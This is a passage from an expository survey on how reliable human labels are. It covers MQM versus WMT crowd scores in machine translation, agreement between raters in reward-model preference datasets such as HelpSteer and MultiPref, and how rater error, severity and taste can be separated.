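The new labels also changed which metrics looked good. For Chinese-to-English, the simple baseline metrics, which compare the wording of a translation with a reference, had an average Kendall correlation of 0.514 under WMT labels, far above the 0.309 for all metrics. Under MQM labels, the baseline average fell to 0.343, below the 0.443 for all metrics. A developer choosing between a simple metric and a learned one could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which labels they used.

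When the researchers added human translations to the systems, the metrics' correlations with MQM fell sharply, as the third row of the table shows. The metrics ranked machine systems fairly well but often failed to score the better human translations above them. The WMT labels had hidden this weakness because WMT's raters often made the same mistake, so the metrics' correlations with their scores fell much less.

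### How far MQM raters agree

A low correlation between WMT and MQM scores can't show which is right. The study's best support for MQM is that a separate group of professionals, using a simple scale, also ranked the human translations first. A "platinum standard" should also give similar results whoever applies it, but the evidence that MQM does so is weaker.

Freitag and colleagues gave each rater about the same number of segments from each system, so the raters' average penalties should have been similar. They ranged from 1.69 to 2.45 for English-to-German (roughly 20% either side of the mean) and from 3.50 to 6.27 for Chinese-to-English (roughly 30%). The 2.77-point gap for Chinese-to-English is more than three times the gap between the best and worst machine systems. Such rater differences have little effect on the ranking of systems, because each rater judged all of them, but they add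 noise to the scores of single segments.

Raters also differed in the kinds of error they marked. One Chinese-to-English rater deducted more than three times as many points for fluency errors as another. Among the English-to-German raters, one often used the category for awkward style and another hardly used it.

To measure agreement, the researchers sorted MQM scores into seven bins: zero, five bands of about five points each, and 25 itself. Average agreement between pairs of raters was 0.584 for English-to-German and 0.412 for Chinese-to-English. The wide bins hide some disagreements and exaggerate others. Scores of 0.1 and 4.1 count as agreement, while the 2.1 and 6.1 in the postponed-meeting example count as disagreement. Most English-to-German scores were probably in the lowest two bins, since even the worst system averaged only 2.99.

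Different groups of raters may also mean different things by "major." The English-to-German raters called 27% of mistranslations major, while the Chinese-to-English raters called 72% major. Chinese may be harder to translate into English, or those raters may have been stricter. An MQM score of 5 in one direction therefore may not mean the same quality as a 5 in the other.

Some penalties may be undeserved. In English-to-German, human translations lost more points for additions than machine translations, 0.067 per segment against 0.025. Freitag and colleagues suggest that the translators may have added words that were accurate in context and made the text clearer. Because an addition is defined as information absent from the source, a rater could still mark those words as errors.

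Later studies found low agreement in larger datasets. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, analysed MQM data from WMT's 2023 evaluation and their own data from 70 language pairs, where two professionals annotated each segment. Krippendorff's alpha for the scores was below 0.667, a common threshold for tentative conclusions, on the WMT data and nearly all 70 pairs. For English-to-Hindi and English-to-Thai it was near zero or negative, which suggests a problem in one round of annotation. The researchers caution that 0.667 may be unrealistic for such a subjective task.

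They also used the *F1 score* to measure whether raters mark the same places. F1 treats one rater's marks as correct, then combines the share of a second rater's marks that match the first's with the share of the first rater's marks that the second found. Even when a one-character overlap counted as a match, F1 was only 0.51 on the WMT data and 0.36 on the 70 pairs.

Raters agreed more on major errors (0.45) than on minor ones (0.33) in the WMT data, but less on major errors (0.20) than on minor ones (0.27) in the 70 pairs. Agreement on which segments had no errors was only 0.10 and 0.18. These segments were often several paragraphs long, so raters could disagree about whether a whole segment was error-free because of one comma.

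Much of the disagreement comes from errors that raters overlook. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators existing MQM marks to correct, without telling them who had made the marks. The marks came from the translator correcting them, a colleague or an automatic system. The table shows changes as a share of the original number of human marks.

| Direction | Whose marks | Deleted | Added |
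|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-to-English | Own | 11% | 30% |
| Chinese-to-English | Colleague's | 25% | 59% |
| English-to-German | Own | 10% | 41% |
| English-to-German | Colleague's | 21% | 55% |

Raters who reviewed their own work kept most of their marks but found many errors they had missed. The absence of a mark is therefore weak evidence that a phrase is correct. They deleted a colleague's marks at least twice as often as their own, which suggests differences between raters as well as lapses of attention.

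Raters may disagree even more than this, because some reviewers accept the annotations they are shown. Riley and colleagues added false major-error marks to words that no rater had marked. Reviewers left 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English and 25% in English-to-German, and one rater left 79% unchanged.

Before any review, two raters agreed on whether one translation was better than, worse than or equal to another in about 53% of Chinese-to-English comparisons and 57% of English-to-German ones. One MQM rater's score for a single segment is therefore a noisy label.

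### Expertise or protocol?

MQM differs from WMT's crowd scoring in both its raters and its method, so the 2021 rankings alone can't show which difference mattered more. The 0–6 ratings help separate the two effects.

Crowd workers and professionals used the same 0–6 scale, so comparing their scores shows mainly the effect of expertise. In English-to-German, the crowd gave Human-A an average of 5.20 and the best machine system 5.11, a gap of 0.09. The professionals gave them 4.90 and 3.95, a gap of 0.95.

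Yet the crowd ordered the English-to-German systems quite well. Going by the published scores, it put 41 of the 45 pairs of systems in the same order as MQM did, while WMT's ratings did so for 29. In Chinese-to-English, the crowd matched MQM on only 27 of 45 pairs, little better than guessing. The crowd gave three ratings per segment for English-to-German but only one for Chinese-to-English, where the machine systems were also closer in quality. Both differences probably contributed, so some of the problems attributed to crowd workers may come from having too few ratings.

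Professionals used both MQM and the 0–6 scale, so comparing their results shows the effect of the protocol. The two methods ranked the systems almost identically, though the choice of MQM weights had favoured this. Scores for single segments matched less well, with a Kendall correlation of about 0.5. Average agreement between raters was higher under MQM, at 0.584 for English-to-German and 0.412 for Chinese-to-English, compared with 0.304 and 0.169 on the 0–6 scale. Marking errors first seems to make professionals more consistent, although the bins used may have inflated MQM's agreement and the two groups of raters were different people.

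Freitag and colleagues also argue that MQM separates close systems better. Their example is Tencent and DiDi in Chinese-to-English, which are 0.04 apart on the professionals' 0–6 scale and, in the published table, 0.29 apart under MQM. But MQM's scale is longer, and as a share of the spread between the best and worst machine systems, the gaps are similar, at 29% on the 0–6 scale and 35% under MQM. The researchers judged professional 0–6 ratings good enough for a competition like WMT, at a third of the price of MQM.

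Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, also held the raters constant, with the same three professionals annotating each translation in three settings. According to Almaghout and colleagues' summary, raters agreed more about which translation was better, and marked errors more consistently, when they annotated two translations side by side. The format therefore affects reliability even among the same experts.

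However, marking errors does not make up for a lack of skill. For *IndicMT Eval*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2022) wanted MQM labels for translations from English into Tamil, Gujarati, Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam. They first asked crowd workers who were native speakers of these languages for direct scores, but the scores were highly subjective, and workers who saw a reference translation tended to overlook errors. When they then had crowd workers mark errors under MQM, the annotations were still inconsistent.

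They tried two fixes. In one, three workers annotated the same segments and then met to settle their differences, in the hope of reaching a common standard. In the other, a fourth worker merged the three sets of annotations. Neither produced satisfactory agreement, so the researchers hired bilingual language experts with translation experience. On 200 segments per language, two experts' scores had Kendall correlations from 0.52 for Marathi to 0.61 for Malayalam. Ignoring ties, the experts put 76% to 80% of segment pairs in the same order. Sai and colleagues give no such figures for the crowd workers, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

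Sai and colleagues slightly improved COMET, a translation metric already trained on other human ratings, by training it further on the expert labels. Its average segment-level Kendall correlation with held-out expert scores rose from 0.367 to 0.393. When they left one language out of the training data, the correlation for that language still rose slightly in all five cases.

"Expertise" includes command of both languages, training in translation and care over the work. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) came close to isolating the effect of translation training. They collected annotations of 600 English-to-Russian translations under RATE, an error-marking protocol with five levels of severity. Some raters were professional linguists, and others were native Russian speakers with certified advanced English but no training in translation. The researchers compared each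 group's annotations with those of two other professionals, and did the same for existing WMT annotations, which other raters had made using Error Span Annotation.

| Raters | Translations shown | F1 for marked errors | Serious errors found | Better translation identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | Two together | 45.5% | 65.3% | 75.3% |
| Untrained bilinguals | Two together | 42.8% | 55.7% | 68.0% |
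| Untrained bilinguals | One at a time | 37.7% | 49.8% | 65.0% |
| WMT annotators | WMT's standard format | 20.6% | 26.6% | 42.7% |

Under the same protocol, the professionals found more of the serious errors than the untrained bilinguals and more often picked the better translation. Their lead in F1 on overall error marking was less than 3 points, smaller than the gain of about 5 points the bilinguals got from seeing two translations together. Seeing both also raised the bilinguals' success in picking the better translation by 3 points, but that could easily be chance, since there were only 300 pairs.

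Of the errors the WMT annotators marked, 62% matched a professional's, but they found only 12% of the professionals' errors. They marked so few that many pairs probably ended in ties, which may explain why they picked the better translation less than half the time. Both the people and the protocol differed, so these results can't be attributed entirely to either.

These results suggest that selected bilinguals can do much of what the Indian crowd workers couldn't, at least for a well-resourced language pair. Popov and colleagues put the cost of annotating 10,000 segments once at about $48,900 for professionals and $6,500 for untrained bilinguals, so seven bilingual annotations would cost less than one professional annotation.

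## Agreement between raters in preference data

People who label preference pairs for reward models usually see only a prompt and two responses, whereas translation raters can check a translation against its source. Which response is better may depend on what the labelers think the user wanted. How often they agree depends on who they are, what they are asked and which answers they can choose from.

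### How researchers collect preferences

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected nearly 65,000 comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts for OpenAI. They hired freelancers by the hour and trained them on a shared set of comparisons, sometimes showing them straight away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They kept only the freelancers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before seeing the post, raters wrote down what they took each summary in a pair to mean. They then compared the summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better.

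About 40 contractors judged responses to a wide range of requests for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, chose these contractors partly by how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own. Each rater ranked four to nine responses to a prompt at once, which saves time because a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The researchers encouraged ties but dropped them in training. They also asked raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so a careful rater could prefer one response in training and another in evaluation without making a mistake.

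Anthropic gave its raters less guidance. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowd workers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected regular workers by how well they wrote rather than by how much they agreed with others. They told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work.

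Some newer projects recruit specialists. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,400 raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 pairs. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed software engineering experience. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, paid professional designers about $90 an hour to compare AI-generated graphics such as posters and logos.

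The designers had to pick the left or the right image. HelpSteer3 raters also had to choose one response, and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not call a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) used the same options in an earlier NVIDIA dataset to keep raters from avoiding a choice. When two responses had equal helpfulness scores, raters still showed an overall preference in 45.5% of cases. A forced choice may therefore capture differences that separate scores miss, though it can also produce a random label when a rater has no preference.

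Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% when they judged helpfulness alone and 66.53% when they judged safety alone. An overall question leaves each rater to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

Many preference pairs get only one label. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters some shared questions, but usually collected one label each to cover more comparisons. According to Zhu and colleagues, the training sets of HPSv2 and HPSv3, two collections of image preferences, also have one rater per pair. NVIDIA's recent datasets, with three to five raters, and MultiPref, with four labels for each of 10,461 pairs, are exceptions. Two of MultiPref's four labels come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowd workers. *ResponseRank*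 (2025) used MultiPref to test a training method, but kept one random label per training pair to imitate typical practice.

### Measured agreement

A few more studies report agreement figures. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare chatbots' answers to the 80 questions in the MT-Bench test. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) had crowd workers score each response separately. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later calculated agreement from the individual labels in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) had three people compare 400 pairs of AI-generated images.

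In the table, "history" marks studies of models that newer ones surpassed long ago. Kappa is quadratic-weighted except in the last row, which uses Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters.

| Data | Raters | Answer options | Agreement rate | Chance-corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 (history) | Trained freelancers, at least 21 | Nine-point confidence scale | 72% | None |
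| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 (history) | About 40 screened contractors | Ranking of 4–9 responses, ties allowed | 72.6% | None |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022 (history) | Crowd workers, about 20 of whom supplied 80% of the data | Choice with graded strength | 63%, between workers and researchers | None |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 2023 (history) | 58, mostly graduate students | A, B or tie | 63–67% with ties, 81–82% without | None |
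| *HelpSteer2*, 2024 | About 1,000 crowd workers, at least 3 per response | Five-point score for each response | None | κ 0.465 at first, 0.791 after filtering |
| MultiPref, 2024, from Zhang and colleagues | 189 or 227 by different counts, 4 per pair | Significantly or slightly better, or tie | None | κ 0.268 |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 2025 | Crowd workers, 3–5 per pair | Forced choice with three strengths | None | κ 0.489 raw, 0.878 after filtering |
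| *HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025 | More than 6,400, many of them specialists, 3–5 per pair | Forced choice with three strengths | None | κ 0.890 after filtering |
| *TASTE*, 2026 | 10 designers, 5 per pair | Forced choice | None | α about 0.19 |
| *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, 2026 | 3 | A, B or tie | 83.8% without ties | κ 0.49 with ties |

Raters in the two OpenAI projects agreed about 72% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 if they picked each side equally often. Anthropic's lower figure measures how often crowd workers agreed with researchers rather than with one another, so it is not directly comparable. It comes from about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were unrepresentative.

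Screening raters did not clearly help. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group without the screening test, and its members agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more than the screened group. Perhaps the second group judged easier pairs. Difficulty can affect agreement. In the summarisation project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest.

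Small samples make some agreement figures more uncertain. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) reports agreement of 0.93 on a narrow task, judging how a tutor responds to a pupil's mistake, but only 57 pairs had two labels. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), researchers double-checked 5% of 1,331 pairs, or about 67, and found agreement of around 80%. The 95% confidence interval for a sample of that size is roughly 70% to 90%.

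Raters don't always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and chose the same response as before in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% for pairs where they had first rated one response much better and 58.6% where they had rated it slightly better. That gap could be chance in a sample this small, but the researchers used only the "much better" pairs to test models.

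### Ties, scales and filters

Dropping ties can raise agreement substantially. For the first turn of the MT-Bench conversations, 721 pairs of human votes gave 63% agreement. Removing every pair with a tie vote left 479 pairs and raised agreement to 81%. These figures imply that the two votes matched in only about 27% of the removed pairs. Chance agreement also rises, from 33% with three options to 50% with two. Agreement corrected for chance is about 0.45 with ties and 0.62 without, so the same people look much more reliable when their hardest decisions are excluded.

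The rating scale also affects measured agreement. Raters who choose "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" disagree about the winner, while raters who choose "A slightly better" and "A much better" disagree only about the margin. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalises the first disagreement no more than the second, although only the first affects a reward model trained on winners alone. Weighted kappa can therefore be high even when many of the winner labels conflict.

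How raters use the scale can also affect kappa. In HelpSteer3, raters from the company Scale AI often chose the middle strength, "better", while raters from Translated, the company that handled the non-English material, more often chose "slightly better". Kappa was between 0.894 and 0.897 for the Scale AI data and 0.857 for the Translated data. A disagreement of the same size lowers weighted kappa less when labels are more widely spread, so the Scale AI raters' preference for stronger ratings could explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two companies may have trained their raters differently, or that the non-English prompts were easier and produced more similar responses.

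Filtering has the largest effect in these figures. The raw labels in HelpSteer2-Preference had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping only the three most similar labels for each pair, and removing pairs where even those three differed by more than two points, raised kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, for example because two raters slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other, raised it to 0.878.

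Keeping the most similar labels raises agreement even when raters guess. If five people choose A or B by tossing coins, at least three of them always match, so the three labels the researchers keep agree perfectly. With four coin-tossers, the three most similar labels agree 75% of the time on average, which gives a kappa of 0.5. The effect is weaker with six answer options, and it disappears for pairs that had only three raters. But a kappa calculated after this selection doesn't measure how often a new rater would agree with the recorded label.

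HelpSteer2 used a similar filter for its helpfulness scores. Kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the researchers clarified the instructions, removed unreliable raters and kept the three most similar scores. It reached 0.791 after they removed the roughly 10% of samples with the largest remaining disagreements. By then they and their contractor had excluded about half of the annotations. Some of the improvement may be real, because clearer instructions can make raters more consistent, but the published figures don't separate that from the effect of discarding annotations.

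Agreement on whether a response was coherent stayed low even after filtering, with a kappa of 0.428. Most responses were coherent, so raters had few real differences to agree on.

Zhang and colleagues restored the high-disagreement items that the released HelpSteer2 dataset leaves out. With those items included, kappa was 0.389 for HelpSteer2, compared with 0.268 for MultiPref. Raters preferred different responses in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting pairs where every rater had at most a slight preference. These figures are probably a better guide to agreement in ordinary preference labels than the 0.8 to 0.9 reported after filtering.

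Filtering explains only part of the drop from 0.791 to 0.389. The higher figure measures agreement on the score of one response, while the lower one measures agreement on preferences, which Zhang and colleagues calculated by subtracting one response's score from the other's. Subtraction removes the quality the two responses share but keeps the errors in both scores. For example, if single scores have a reliability of 0.6, the scores of the two responses correlate at 0.3, and the errors are independent, then the difference between the scores has a reliability of (0.6 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.43.

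In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters stated their preferences directly for largely the same responses, and the raw labels had a higher kappa of 0.489. Asking for a preference may therefore be more reliable than subtracting scores, though the two figures use different scales.

### How practice differs from translation research

Translation researchers can often measure the noise in their labels because they have several ratings of the same text and an expert standard, such as professional MQM ratings, to compare them with. WMT's 2020 dataset is an exception because it averaged less than one score per segment.

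With one label per pair, nobody can measure the noise from the labels alone. Imagine one dataset in which every rater would have made the recorded choice, and another in which a fifth of the labels are coin tosses. Both contain the same kind of record, a winner for each pair. If a reward model predicts 75% of the held-out labels, its errors could come from the model or from the labels. (Agreement between raters also limits how accurate any evaluator can appear.)

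A second label would reveal disagreement but not a mistake that both raters make, such as trusting a convincing but broken link. Translation researchers can look for shared mistakes by bringing in professionals. Most preference datasets have no comparable standard. The early OpenAI projects used the researchers' judgment as a reference, but on one set of summaries the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, while raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. Agreement among researchers reached about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons, but their judgments were then no longer independent.

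Some of these differences come from the task. A source text limits what a translation can mean, so a trained translator can point to an omission or a mistranslation. A request to a chatbot may leave the length, tone and level of detail open, and expertise can't settle which answer a particular user should prefer. Even the experienced professional designers in TASTE had an alpha of about 0.19. Agreement beyond chance was roughly twice as high for typography and spatial accuracy as for colour harmony, perhaps because the first two are easier to check against a brief or the rules of the craft.

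Expert translation raters also disagree, so the task doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Pairs of MQM raters gave the same verdict (better, worse or equal) in only 53% to 57% of comparisons, compared with 63% to 67% with three options on MT-Bench. These figures don't suggest that translation labels are inherently less noisy, but the materials and methods differ too much to show which task is harder.

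Researchers choose how many labels to collect per pair and what to publish about them. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 had several labels per item, but their public versions contained only combined labels until Zhang and colleagues released the individual ones with the creators' help. In translation, by contrast, Knowles could recalculate old WMT rankings from the original scores. Preference researchers could also use experts more often for law, code or science, where many answers are right or wrong.

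Some recent preference projects collect more labels where they matter most. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, has a median of two raters per training item and at least three per test item. *Reward Lightning* (2026) collected 64,390 pairs of AI-generated videos and measured agreement on 1,000 of them, finding a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68 after several rounds of rater training. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) took all its preference labels from GPT-4 but had three PhD students independently label 300 pairs. The students agreed with one another 77% to 80% of the time.

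Measuring agreement need not take many extra labels. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, collecting a second label for 400 pairs would add 4% to the number of labels. If raters agreed on 72% of those 400 pairs, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 4 percentage points either side of that figure.

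## Random error, rater habits and real differences of opinion

Two raters may disagree because one of them misread a response or because they want different things from a chatbot, and an agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these causes. This matters because collecting more ratings can average out mistakes but won't remove real differences in preference. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the term "human label variation" for differences between plausible labels, which can arise because an item is ambiguous, a rater is unsure or several answers are right.

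### The parts of a rating

The simple model X = T + E puts everything except an item's true score into one error term. With enough ratings, researchers can split that term into three:

score = quality + severity + taste + occasion error

- *Quality* is the part of the score that all raters share.
- *Severity* is a rater's habit of scoring high or low on every item.
- *Taste* is a rater's lasting reaction to one particular item, beyond what quality and severity explain.
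- *Occasion error* changes from one sitting to the next, for example through tiredness or a different guess.

This approach comes from generalizability theory, a branch of test design. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), which applies the theory to ratings by language models, separates effects that reorder items from effects that only shift every score. A human rater's severity shifts all their scores, while taste and occasion error reorder items. In a preference pair, severity cancels out because the same person judges both responses, but other habits, such as favouring the response on the left, still affect the result.

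| Design | What it can separate |
|---|---|
| One rating per item | Nothing |
| One rater scores the same items twice | Occasion error from everything stable |
| Several raters score the same items once (crossed raters) | Quality and severity, with taste and occasion error still mixed |
| Several raters score the same items twice | All four parts |

The third design cannot separate the highest-level interaction from pure error. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) had the same limit in automated essay scoring because it had only one score for each combination of conditions. Most preference datasets with several raters also have this problem, since each rater judges a pair once.

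In the earlier example of translation scores, real quality contributes a variance of 240 and error contributes 160. If that error is made up of 80 from taste and 80 from occasion error, the scores of two raters correlate at 240/400, or 0.6. One rater's scores from two sittings correlate at 320/400, or 0.8, because the rater's taste is the same in both sittings, as is the quality of the items. The difference of 0.2 is the share of the total variance that comes from taste.

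The split also determines which extra ratings help. If one person rates each item four times, occasion error falls from 80 to 20 but taste stays at 80, so the average has a reliability of 240/340, or 0.71, as a measure of shared quality. If four people each rate the item once, occasion error and taste each fall to 20, and reliability rises to 0.86. The effect of severity on the average also shrinks as the number of raters grows, and it cancels from comparisons between items if the same people rate everything. Errors that all raters make remain in the average.

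### What happens when people rate twice

Psychologists have used repeated ratings to study taste. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* had people rate the same faces in two blocks. For the gender of unfamiliar faces, a rater's two sets of scores correlated at 0.87, and the scores of different raters at 0.79. For dominance, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37. By the calculation above, taste accounts for about 8% of the variance in gender ratings and occasion error for about 13%. For dominance ratings, the shares are about 25% and 38%.

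Liking depends even more on the person. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, raters' repeated scores correlated at only 0.49 on average, but private taste made up 59% to 75% of the variance that was stable over time. Ratings can therefore be unreliable and still reflect real differences in taste.

*Consistency is Key* (2023), a systematic review with some annotation experiments, found that work on language processing rarely reports whether annotators agree with themselves. The 2007 translation evaluation is an exception, and its raters agreed with themselves more than with one another.

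There is little evidence on chatbot responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged pairs of responses to their own past queries, then judged them again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same response 68.0% of the time, but in only 17 of the 29 pairs where they had first marked one response "slightly" better.

If a rater picks their usual side with probability p each time, the chance that they make the same choice twice is p² + (1 − p)². If that chance is 68%, p is 0.8. Two people with identical leanings would then also agree only 68% of the time, which is close to the 72% agreement between raters in OpenAI's early projects. Occasion error alone could therefore produce agreement that low. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and the memory study let raters answer "about the same".

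Raters are more consistent on other tasks. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked annotators how similar two responses were, then showed them some pairs again after a delay and in the reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. Two random ratings would be that close 52% of the time, so the test is lenient, but random raters would not have passed it every time. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had ten annotators rate items under differently worded instructions and reported a kappa of 0.80 for human robustness to rewording.

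In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) analysed a dataset that comes closer to separating error from opinion. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs by whether the second sentence followed from the first, and explained their labels. Two months later, the same four judged the pooled labels and explanations without knowing who had written them.

Chew and colleagues defined error in two ways: as a departure from the consensus, and as a label that the rater later rejected. The rate of departures from the consensus varied more between items than between raters, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on a log-odds scale. The rate of later rejections varied more between raters (1.19) than between items (0.05). In the fitted models, a typical rater departed from the consensus about 18% of the time but later rejected only about 7% of their own labels, so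 raters probably still stood by many of their minority labels. However, the study had only four raters, so the 7% could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 21%, and accepting an old explanation is easier than making the same choice again from scratch.

Some disagreement may arise because raters have not read the same words. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 preference pairs so that raters had to move the mouse over words to read them. Three people judged each pair. They often skipped the later parts of responses, and they reread at least one section in 54% of trials. Agreement tended to be higher when raters reread sections, and lower when they read for a long time or moved often between sections. Harder pairs could cause both slow reading and disagreement, so the study doesn't show that more careful reading would increase agreement.

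### Why raters split in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement in preference data reflects differences in what people want rather than mistakes. They studied the divided pairs described earlier, which make up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In a smaller group, 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each response had at least one rater who strongly preferred it.

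The researchers read 100 pairs that had divided raters in each dataset to build a list of ten causes. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their agreement had a kappa of about 0.6. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to about 160%.

| Cause | What raters may have differed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
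| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Refusals because a task is beyond the model | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
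| Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | Whether a mistake is noticeable or important | 14% | 24% |

One HelpSteer2 prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database system). One response described the server in the first person, and the other printed a command prompt. Both are reasonable interpretations of the request, so raters might disagree about which is better even if they were more careful.

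Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences influence more than 75% of the disagreements. But their "errors" category refers to mistakes in the responses. None of their ten categories covers raters who misread a response or clicked the wrong button, so the frequencies don't measure how common such slips are. Differences in length and format are also common in pairs on which all raters agree, so finding one in a pair that divides them doesn't prove that it caused the disagreement.

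Random error could also produce many divided pairs. If four raters share a leaning and each follows it 80% of the time, they will be unanimous in only 41% of pairs, ignoring ties. The taxonomy gives plausible reasons for people to differ, but repeat ratings are needed to show whether the same people would differ in the same way again.

### Reward models on divided pairs

A reward model should not treat a split among raters like a unanimous choice, whatever caused the split. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, using the majority label for some and every rater's label for others. They tested the models on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

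The models often strongly favoured one response in divided pairs. One model, trained to predict combined HelpSteer2 scores, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner. The average gap was still 1.22 points for divided pairs and 1.34 for those with strong preferences on both sides, compared with 0.86 when most raters called a tie.

The researchers then tested whether a small gap could identify pairs that divided raters. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a measure ranks a random divided pair as more divisive than a random agreed one. The standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and training on every rater's label did not help.

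Even a perfectly trained standard model would lose information, because it gives each response a single number. It should give two responses equal scores both when every rater finds them equally good and when half the raters strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative gives each response a score with a mean and a variance, so the difference between two responses' scores follows a normal distribution. Differences between −0.5 and 0.5 count as a tie, differences of up to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and larger ones as a strong preference. Training adjusts the distribution to match the share of raters who gave each label. If the difference has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of raters will choose a tie and almost none will have a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it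 predicts that 20% will choose a tie, 23% will strongly prefer the first response and 23% the second.

| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

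The mean-and-variance model identified pairs that divided raters better than the standard models did, without losing accuracy, though its AUROC of about 0.6 is modest. Because each rater labelled a pair only once, the model's variance combines differences in taste with raters' inconsistency from one occasion to another. A wide distribution may mean that raters held opposing views or that they were all unsure.

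An AI judge using a prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark also picked a winner in 74% of MultiPref pairs where raters were divided, compared with 73% of pairs where they agreed on a preference and 43% where they agreed on a tie. When raters disagreed about whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge preferred the complying response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. A model trained to refuse in disputed cases would therefore lose points under this judge, even though many raters support refusing.

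### Answers without a stable preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether many of these labels express preferences at all. They draw on survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions often correlated weakly over time. Some respondents seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, and researchers call such answers "non-attitudes". Other people form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out at the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but they worry more about unfamiliar or value-laden questions.

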